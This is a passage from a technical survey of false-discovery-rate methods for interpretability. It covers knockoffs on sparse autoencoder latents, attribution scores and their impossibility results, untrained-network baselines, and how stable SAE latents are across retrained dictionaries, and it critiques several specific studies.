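2. Generate new outcomes from this fitted model, with normal noise of the estimated size.
3. Recalculate all the W's from the new outcomes and estimate the ratio again.
4. Repeat many times, and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error.

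These standard errors were close to the true ones except at the largest values of W, where they were unreliable. Few W's are that large, and almost none of them are negative, so the estimate there depends mostly on extending the fitted curve. The strongest features on a list are therefore likely to be real, but the exact values of their estimated local rates are unreliable.

### Mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs

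The HIV data that Fan and colleagues used, which are separate from the HIV study that Efron analysed, also show how much the quality of selections can vary within a list. For each drug, the data cover between 630 and 850 virus samples and record each sample's mutations and its resistance to the drug. An independent study lists mutations that are significantly more common in patients who have taken that class of drug than in untreated patients, which provides a check on the selections.

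Xiang and colleagues ran the knockoff procedure with a target FDR of 20% for three drugs, amprenavir, indinavir and nelfinavir. They divided each drug's selected mutations into three equal groups by the size of W and counted how many in each group were missing from the independent list. The share of apparent false discoveries rose steeply from the group with the largest W's to the group just above the cutoff. The ratio of negative to positive W's in each group showed roughly the same pattern without using the list.

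The smoothed estimates were mostly conservative. For nelfinavir, the estimated ratio was above the share of mutations missing from the list in all but one range of W. Xiang and colleagues also pooled seven drugs, after dividing each drug's W's by their largest absolute value. The pooled estimate was close to 1 for small W's and fell to nearly zero at about half the maximum, and it was at or above the observed share in nearly every range.

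The list is an imperfect check because a mutation can cause resistance without being on it, which would make the observed shares too high. Even so, a biologist who selects mutations at a target of 20% should trust those near the cutoff much less than the target suggests.

### Knockoffs applied to SAE latents

Enkhbayar was the first to apply knockoffs to SAE latents. The study uses 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of Pythia-70M's fourth layer. It keeps the 512 latents with the highest average activation, builds Gaussian knockoff copies of them, and fits an L1-penalised logistic regression to the 512 latents and their 512 copies. The W statistics range from −0.445 to 1.553. With a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff is 0.158, and 129 latents pass.

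Keeping only the most active latents is a legitimate way to shorten the search, because it doesn't use the labels. But the test then checks only whether a latent adds information about the label beyond the other 511 that the study kept. It doesn't account for the 32,256 left out, so a selected latent may predict the label only because it correlates with one of those.

For 129 latents to pass at a target of 10%, one plus the number of latents at or below −0.158 must be no more than 12.9, so at most 11 latents can be that low. If the copies are valid, about 11 or fewer of the 129 selected latents are null.

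Those errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over the list. The most negative W is −0.445, so the latents with a W above 0.445, which include the ten strongest, have no negative counterparts. The estimated false selections all have a W between 0.158 and 0.445. A latent just above the cutoff could therefore have a probability of being false far above the 10% target, as in the HIV data. Enkhbayar does not estimate local rates, but Xiang and colleagues' method could do so from the 512 values of W alone.

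A latent that misses the cutoff is not necessarily null. The signs of the W's are evidence against Enkhbayar's conclusion that the unselected 75% carry no information relevant to sentiment. Of these 383 latents, 203 have a positive W and 180 have a zero or negative one. Up to 11 of the negative ones are at or below −0.158, which leaves at least 169 to compare with the 203. If all 203 were null, the two counts should be about equal. The difference suggests that about 30 unselected latents are real, though chance could move that number up or down by about 20. Any real latents with negative W's would add to the total.

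Enkhbayar also misreads negative W's. Half of all null latents should have them by chance, and the procedure depends on that. Enkhbayar describes five latents with W's between −0.297 and −0.445 as actively misleading, on the grounds that their copies provide a more useful signal, but the copies contain no information about the label beyond what the originals contain.

The study also reports a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4, the average W of the selected latents divided by the average absolute W of the rest. Selecting latents for their high W's guarantees a ratio well above 1. Choosing the top quarter of random numbers from N(0,1) would give about 2, which is within the range of 2 to 3 that Enkhbayar calls meaningful.

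### Are the copies valid?

All these calculations assume that the copies have the exchange property. The study draws the copies from a normal model, although Enkhbayar writes that the method does not assume normality. One of the ten strongest latents is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. On the rest it is exactly zero, while its copy is zero plus noise. The copy is therefore often negative, which an SAE latent never is.

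Normal copies also preserve only the correlations between latents. Suppose latent A fires only when latent B is very active, and the label depends on whether B passes some high level. A is null because it adds no information about the label once B is fully known, but it still helps the probe detect that level. A's copy reproduces its correlation with B but not the threshold, so the copy helps less and A would tend to have a positive W.

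The study's choice of D is another weakness. It sets the value for every latent to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, capped at 0.95. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be tiny in large problems, which makes the copies almost identical to the originals and greatly reduces power. One pair of near-duplicates among the 512 latents is enough to cause this for all of them.

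Enkhbayar does not report D. The study adds 0.002 to every variance to keep the calculation stable, so D could be as low as 0.004. The latent active on 5.2% of sentences has a variance of at least 0.47, judging from its average activation, so its correlation with its copy could be above 0.99.

It is therefore surprising that 129 latents passed. Perhaps D was larger than this, or many latents have strong effects. Null latents may also have scored higher than their copies because the copies were poor imitations, in which case the list could contain many more than 11 false selections. Comparing the data before and after a swap, or running the procedure on simulated labels, could help decide between these explanations, but the study reports neither check.

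The study's only measure of prediction is a training accuracy of 77.4%, which it attributes to two different models. According to a figure caption, the model used only the 129 selected latents, but according to the results section, it used all 512 latents and their copies. The difference matters because a model with more columns can fit random labels more closely. If 4,096 sentences had random labels, an unpenalised linear classifier would reach a training accuracy of about 72% with 1,024 columns and about 57% with 129. An L1 penalty would lower both figures, but choosing the 129 columns using the same sentences would raise the second. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided this problem.

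A researcher could strengthen the study by first clustering near-duplicate latents, as one could for the mfdr, and keeping one from each cluster. Each remaining latent could also have its own entry in D, which Candès and colleagues recommend because it allows most copies to differ more from their originals. For large problems, they describe a faster approximation that works on blocks of correlated candidates. The copies are random, so the researcher should also repeat the procedure with new ones. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and another seed would probably have given a somewhat different list.

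## Attribution scores and what a null means for them

An attribution score describes how the network's output depends on a candidate, whereas probes and knockoffs test candidates against a label attached to the texts. Researchers score every input variable or internal unit and report the top few. They search as many candidates as with probes and knockoffs, but it is less clear what would make a selection false.

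### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Let F be the network's output, such as the log-odds that a review is positive, and let x hold the values of d candidates for one text. The simplest score for candidate j is the gradient ∂F/∂xⱼ, the change in output per unit change in the candidate. Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, it is zero where the output has levelled off, even if removing the candidate would change the output a great deal.

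Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, often all zeros, to x:

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley values come from game theory, and the SHAP software estimates them. Let v(S) be the average output when the candidates in a set S keep their values and the others vary. The score is a weighted average of what candidate j adds to each set S that does not contain it:

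Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The methods can disagree even on simple functions. Suppose the output is a × b², where a and b are the activations of two latents, both equal to 1, and the baseline is zero for both. The gradients are 1 for a and 2 for b, and the integrated gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither latent has any effect without the other.

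Each of these scores describes one text. For claims about a network in general, researchers average the scores over a data set, but positive and negative values can then cancel. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, notes that this hides symmetric effects. If the output is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the gradient 2x averages to zero, although the output depends on x alone. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but any candidate with an effect then has a positive average, so the scores of weak candidates no longer centre on zero.

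### Why "no effect" is almost always false

The obvious null hypothesis, that a candidate has no effect on the output, is false for nearly every candidate, because a trained network is a fixed function and changing almost any input changes the output at least slightly. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, give this as the reason a conditional independence test such as knockoffs cannot usefully test that null. A correct local fdr would be close to zero for nearly all candidates, whether their effects are large or trivial. The exceptions, such as a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, can be found without statistics.

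A null distribution also requires something that varies between repetitions. For one text and one trained network, the gradient is an exact number that comes out the same every time. Each of the following questions has a usable null because it brings in a source of variation:

| Question | Null hypothesis | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature affect the output by more than δ on average? | Its average effect is at most δ | The prompts |
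| Does the feature help predict the real label? | It adds no information beyond the other features | The labelled sample |
| Does the score depend on the training labels? | The labels are unrelated to all the features | The order of the labels |
| Does the feature's value raise this prediction? | Replacement values give outputs at least as high | The replacements |
| Does a highlighted image region differ from a reference? | The average signal is the same in both | The noise in the pixels |

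### Effects above a stated size

Suppose a researcher ablates a latent on 10,000 prompts from separate documents, and the output changes by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.005, so the z-value under a null of zero average effect is 6. If the researcher decides in advance that only average effects above 0.02 matter, the z-value is (0.03 − 0.02)/0.005, or 2.

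These z-values do not fit the usual two-groups model. A latent with a true effect of 0.001 counts as null, but its expected z-value is −3.8 instead of 0. Using N(0,1) as the null would therefore overstate the number of null latents with high z-values. Stephens's ashr could avoid this problem because it estimates the distribution of true effects, which could then be used to calculate the probability that a latent's effect is at most 0.02. That probability would be a local fdr with "negligible" in place of "zero", though applying this method to attribution scores is an extrapolation.

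### Knockoffs inside a neural network

A biologist who trains a network to predict a disease from gene activity usually wants to learn about the disease rather than the network. The null is then the fully conditional one, and an attribution score can replace the lasso coefficient in a knockoff statistic.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed the original features and their copies into an ordinary network. In a nonlinear simulation with 200 or 400 features, this found none of the real ones. They then added a layer with one unit per feature, which receives only that feature and its copy. The two incoming weights, zⱼ and z̃ⱼ, start equal and compete during training. If wⱼ summarises the weights from that unit to the output, the knockoff statistic is

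Wⱼ = (zⱼwⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼwⱼ)²

They tested this design on 1,000 observations of 50 to 3,000 features. 30 of the features were real in the linear model, and 10 were real in the nonlinear one. With a target FDR of 20%, the measured FDR was between 0.7% and 13%, and the method found at least 95% of the real features in every setting.

Scores from DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares activations with a reference, did worse. The FDR reached 32% in one setting, although Lu and colleagues describe it as controlled. Chance may explain part of the excess, since each figure averages only 20 repetitions. The FDR guarantee is also approximate because the copies came from an estimated distribution.

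On the HIV data, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations for amprenavir, all of them on the independent list. Its other application, a study of 98 people, is harder to assess. There it selected eight nutrients and eight groups of gut bacteria as related to body-mass index, and Lu and colleagues found published support for all 16. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, about three of the 16 could be false, so the support for all of them may only mean that published support is easy to find.

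Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, omit the pairing layer. They train the network with a range of L1 penalties and record the largest penalty at which each weight stays nonzero. A feature's importance is the sum of these penalties over its first-layer weights. A second filter also uses the later layers. Aggregated versions repeat the training and keep features selected in enough runs.

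Their target was an FDR of 10%. The table gives the highest rate that any of their filters reached in the possible settings of their appendix:

| Distribution of the features | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 10% |
| Chi-square (skewed) | 22% | 19% |
| Gamma (skewed) | 23% | 29% |

Liao and colleagues acknowledge the excess for gamma features and suspect that their copies, which match only means and covariances, are too simple for skewed data. Normal features could also produce an excess. In one of their main simulations, with three classes and 10 of 100 features related to the outcome, two aggregated filters had an FDR of 29%. In a gamma setting where 40 of the 50 features were related, one filter had an FDR of 25%, higher than the 20% expected from choosing features at random.

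Some of the appendix must be wrong, because it lists settings with 200 related features out of 150. It also reports FDRs of 2% to 25% for settings in which all 150 features are related, so no selection could be false. The simulated features were also all independent, so the results provide little evidence about the correlated candidates for which knockoffs are most useful.

### A normal null for averaged gradients

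Sawaya proves a result that brings gradients closer to ordinary z-values. If a network is trained on n features and each feature's gradient is summed over the training examples, the sums for null features, divided by a common scale, each approach N(0,1) as n grows. This holds for any number of training examples, any depth, and any number of training steps fixed in advance.

The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the data's distribution is unchanged by any rotation that keeps the directions that determine the label fixed. If the network's first layer is fully connected and starts from suitably random weights, training cannot favour one irrelevant direction over another. The part of the gradient vector outside the relevant directions therefore points in a random direction, and each coordinate of a random direction in many dimensions is approximately normal.

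The common scale is unknown, so Sawaya trains separate networks on two halves of the data. If gⱼ and hⱼ are the summed gradients for feature j in the two halves, its mirror statistic is

Mⱼ = sign(gⱼhⱼ) × min(|gⱼ|, |hⱼ|)

A null feature's gradients agree in sign about half the time, so the negative values can set the cutoff, as they do for knockoff statistics.

In simulations with 500 independent normal features, half of them real, three types of network had FDRs between 4.7% and 10.1% at a target of 10%. Power, the share of real features selected, was 83–100% with 2,000 observations, 19–64% with 1,000, and 3–6% with 500.

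Sawaya controls the FDR of the whole list. Because the null is symmetric, the ratio f(−w)/f(w) that Xiang and colleagues use for knockoffs could in principle also give each feature a local FDR. But the rotation condition rules out many kinds of correlation and all discrete features, so SAE latents do not meet it because they include near-duplicates and exact zeros. Sawaya also leaves scores for single inputs as an open problem.

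### Shuffling the labels before training

To get a null distribution for attribution scores, the researcher must retrain the network on K sets of shuffled labels and recalculate the scores each time. Shuffling labels after training would not change the scores, because the gradient of the output does not use the labels. A feature's p-value is (1 + b) / (K + 1), where b is the number of its scores from shuffled labels that are at least as high as its real score. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 retrainings, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

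Shuffling the labels makes them unrelated to every feature at once, so this null is weaker than the one that knockoffs test. As with shuffled activations, the title latent could get a low p-value just because it is correlated with the praise latent.

### Testing a single prediction

Burns and colleagues test features of one input by replacing them. A generative model draws K values for a feature given the rest of the input, and the researcher runs the network on each altered version. If t is the original output and t̃ₖ is the output with replacement k, the p-value is

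(1 + number of t̃ₖ ≥ t) / (K + 1)

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure then selects features. A faster version draws one replacement per feature and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the differences t − t̃. Its FDR guarantee requires these differences to be independent.

They applied the faster version to a photograph of two impala. It selected the animal on the right, and replacing that animal greatly reduced the predicted probability of "impala". Replacing the impala on the left, which the attribution method LIME had selected, made little difference.

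The p-values depend on the replacements. If the generative model reproduced the feature's true distribution given the rest of the input, the original value would be another draw from that distribution. Over many inputs, the p-values would then be close to uniform for every feature, even one that determined the output alone. The method therefore needs replacements that are less informative than real values, such as plain background where an animal stood. A low p-value means the original output is unusually high compared with the outputs from those replacements.

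Other tests are about the content of the input. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023, *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*) compare the image region that an attribution method highlights with the same region of a reference image. Their main null is that the two regions have the same average signal, and they assume normal pixel noise with a known variance. An ordinary test tends to give p-values that are too small because noise in the image also affects which region the method highlights.

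They correct for this with selective inference, in three steps:

1. Vary the difference between the two regions' averages while holding the rest of the data fixed.
2. Find every value of the difference for which the method would highlight the same region. This is feasible because many image networks consist of piecewise linear operations.
3. Calculate the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those values.

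They checked the method on 1,000 pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At a threshold of 0.05, the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the intended level, while the ordinary test did not. For one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

A low p-value here is evidence that two images differ, not that there is a tumour. Healthy brains differ in anatomy, so the null can be false for a healthy patient. The test also does not measure how much the network's prediction depends on the region. With p-values from thousands of scans, a researcher could estimate a local fdr for each highlighted region, but it would be the estimated probability of the same limited null.

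### When scores are no better than guessing

Users often take a score of zero to mean that changing a feature would not affect the output, and a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which integrated gradients and SHAP both have:

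- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also has two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks usually meet this condition. Any test that uses only the scores then satisfies

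specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting a true null, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one, each for the least favourable network. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such test can improve on it.

With one feature, completeness fixes the integrated gradient at F(x) − F(x′), whatever the slope at x. Let x be 1 and the baseline x′ be 0. If the output rises from 0 to 1 by the time the feature reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, the score is 1, but small changes around x = 1 have no effect. If the output falls at first and then climbs back to its starting value at x = 1, the score is 0, but the output is still changing there, possibly steeply.

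Plain gradients are not complete, and they correctly identify sensitivity to small enough changes. For larger changes they can fail as well.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores did poorly in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

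If a score carries no information about whether a feature is null, it has the same distribution for null and real features, so the local fdr, π₀f₀/f, equals π₀ at every score. A researcher who fitted an empirical null to a histogram of Shapley values would still get low local fdrs in the tails. These would identify features with unusual scores, but changing those features might not affect the output.

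The theorem does not rule out calibrated estimates for a particular kind of network, because a local fdr is an average over candidates rather than a worst-case guarantee. A researcher could change a random sample of candidates directly, record which ones affect the output, and estimate the share of null candidates at each score. Knockoff tests remain valid even when the scores are uninformative, but they would have little power.

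Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of interest directly, by running the network on many altered inputs. In their example, the user tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to avoid false positives entirely and detect over 90% of real effects.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this. This is another reason to cluster near-duplicate latents before scoring them.

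### Scores as descriptions of a function

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an attribution score as a descriptive statistic. The score summarises a function, much as a mean summarises a data set, sometimes with reference to a particular input and a distribution of inputs. On this view, an integrated gradient of 0.4 is a correct summary, not a discovery that could be false. Mistakes arise when people use it to answer a question it does not address.

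They compare the belief that a score of zero means a feature is irrelevant to the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that the null is true. They argue that a statistic is useful only if it has a clear relation to an intuitive question. Some explanations meet this standard, such as the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Most attribution methods do not, because they are all presented as measures of importance but often give different results, as in the a × b² example. Bordt and colleagues extend the argument to probes and SAEs.

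Their view agrees with the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to define the question first, and it also implies that some lists of top features need no error rate. If a researcher reports the ten latents with the largest average effects on 1,000 specific prompts, and has measured every effect exactly, none of the ten can be a false discovery. If the claim is about all prompts of that kind, the averages have sampling error, and some of the ten may be on the list only because of which prompts were chosen. A claim that the ten latents carry information about sentiment requires labelled texts and one of the nulls for a real label.

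## Comparing against untrained networks and retrained dictionaries

The two-groups model takes the candidates as given. When a researcher repeats a study, the texts change, but the network and its SAE stay the same. Both were trained from random initial weights, and a researcher cannot tell from a local fdr whether an untrained network would produce equally strong associations, or whether a second SAE trained on the same network would contain the selected latents.

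### Probing untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers averaged its activations within each of 300 sentences from film reviews. They split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and tested each component for correlation with the sentiment label. Some correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but they were weak, and the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after correction for multiple testing.

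A probe on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Random weights preserve information about the words in a text, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The association between activations and sentiment is therefore real, and no correction for multiple testing would remove it.

The paper therefore compares the trained network with untrained ones instead of with chance. The researchers calculate a statistic for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then give the network new random weights B times and repeat the whole analysis each time. The p-value has the same form as the one for shuffled labels:

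(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The p-value is valid for any B because, if the trained network were another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with 100 random networks:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Weights made random | Layers that beat the random networks |
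|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | All | None |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | All except the word embeddings | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none differed significantly from the random networks. Training may still have helped, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and 1,000 sentences may be too few to confirm it.

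The experiment on places separates the contribution of the network's layers from that of its embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. This fell to about 38% after random layers processed them, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. A researcher who compared the final layer only with chance would credit the whole network with information that was mostly in the embeddings.

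### Convincing explanations of random networks

In earlier work, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random networks to test attribution scores for images, which researchers often display as a map of the important pixels. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout. The guided backpropagation maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

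With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the ranking by absolute size stayed similar. A researcher who averages absolute scores to stop positive and negative values from cancelling would therefore discard the signs, which depended most on training.

The result of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from its maps for a random one. If an image contains only one object, a map that outlines it may look right for any network.

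SAEs can also seem interpretable when trained on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to try to identify the tokens on which that latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced every occurrence of a word with fresh noise.

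A random network still gives each word a consistent activation, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens. Latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained networks, but not of the random ones. A good description is not evidence that training produced a latent, though Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find more in trained networks.

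In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting values. A third version let each latent's decoder direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.87 on description quality, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and 0.90.

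The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even so, the probing scores fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that eight random neurons can predict a property fairly well.

### A null distribution for single features

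With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. This is small enough to test a few layers but far too large to test thousands of features. With 10,000 candidates, a Bonferroni correction at 5% would require about 200,000 random networks. With only 100, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at q = 0.1 could never return a list of fewer than 991 candidates.

Single features also lack counterparts. Neuron 200 of the trained network has no particular connection to neuron 200 of a random one. But if the random weights are independent draws from the same distribution, all the neurons in a random layer are statistically alike, so a researcher could pool their scores. The following construction does this to estimate a local fdr. None of the studies in this section has tested it:

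1. Calculate a z-value for every neuron in the trained layer, and estimate the density f.
2. Calculate z-values for the same layer of several random networks, using the same texts and labels.
3. Pool the random networks' z-values and smooth them to get f₀.
4. Calculate π₀f₀(z)/f(z), with π₀ set to 1 as a cautious choice.

Suppose 40 neurons in the trained layer have z-values between 6 and 6.5, and 100 random networks have 1,600 such neurons in total, an average of 16 per network. The estimated local fdr in that interval is 16/40, or 40%. With N(0,1) as the null, the estimate would be practically zero. The pooled null is much wider because random neurons carry real information about the words in a text. It widens further as the researcher adds texts, as an empirical null does when there are trivial effects.

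One weakness of the construction is that training changes every weight, so there may be no group of trained neurons that behaves like random ones. If there is one, f/f₀ should be roughly flat near z = 0, which the researcher can check. Another weakness is that neurons in one network are correlated, so the neurons from 100 networks contain less information than the same number of independent neurons would. Comparing the random networks' separate histograms would show how much they vary.

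The third difficulty is that studying SAE latents would require training a separate SAE for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each SAE, so training 100 would take about 1,200 hours. With pooling, the researcher can use fewer networks. But latents from random networks fire on different kinds of tokens, so the researcher should compare only latents with similar firing rates.

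### Which question a random network answers

A low local fdr from this construction would be evidence that training strengthened a neuron's association with the label. A neuron with a high local fdr could still be related to the label. For example, its activation might closely track the word "awful", which would make it real under the marginal definition, but neurons in a random network might track the word equally well.

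Neither result shows whether the network uses the neuron, because training can create a feature that later layers ignore, and later layers can rely on information that was available before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that the layers that failed the test do contain part-of-speech information, but that much of it was already present in the embeddings.

Other randomizations can test narrower claims. Resetting a single block of layers tests whether that block contributes, and comparing with a partly trained network shows what the rest of training added. Randomly rotating a layer's activations is especially relevant to sparse probes. The rotation preserves everything a linear probe could extract from the whole layer, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. If the best single neuron predicts sentiment better than the best coordinate in nearly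 every rotated copy, sentiment is aligned with individual neurons. Each rotation needs only a matrix multiplication, so a researcher can run thousands.

### Retraining the dictionary

An SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights as well as on the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired latents one to one across the two SAEs to maximize the pairs' average similarity.

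They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Two runs of a 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30% of their latents.

Unmatched latents can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short word fragments.

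In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept only the 64 most active for each token. They estimated each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (probability of at least 0.95), and about 10% were unstable (at most 0.05).

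Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones. Their descriptions more often concerned spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3% in one case) but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

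Whether latents reappear in retrained dictionaries also distinguishes trained from untrained networks, while description scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but many latents still had descriptions that scored well.

### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable latents summarised another's almost as well. They conclude that the unstable latents occupy a reproducible subspace, which each SAE divides into different latents.

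They tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 dimensions. Of the 100 features that generated the data, 80 pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs tended to find the plane itself.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. The unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. Two subspaces this large overlap a good deal whatever their orientation. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain some of the unstable latents.

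### More data and different wording

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before its latents settle. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | L1 SAE |
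|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK variant limits the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token. Sparse-probing accuracy and reconstruction at the smaller sizes were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate whether its latents would reappear.

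These shares may overstate reproducibility, because the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. Different starting weights would probably have produced fewer matches.

A latent can also stop firing when the SAE stays the same but the text is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often latents that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65.0% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Common latents, active on at least half of inputs, stayed active more than 95% of the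 time in both SAEs.

To find the cause, they varied k and the number of latents separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while the number of latents made little difference. With a large k, many latents have scores close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording reorders them. Among active latents nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

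Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that applies when a latent that was active on the original text falls too close to its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the rate for rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The penalty helped only slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma-2-9B.

Some of the dropouts are legitimate, since a latent for a particular word should stop firing when the paraphrase omits that word. The tests also averaged activations over each text, whereas the SAEs had learned to reconstruct single tokens, so the rates for single tokens could differ. The risk for a probing study is that a rare latent's z-value depends on the incidental wording of the texts.

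### Why a real latent may not reappear

A latent's local fdr concerns its relation to the label within one dictionary, not how often training would produce that latent. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that three latents in one SAE point in perpendicular directions, and their activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Only the first is related to the label, with a z-value of 9, while the others have z-values of 0.

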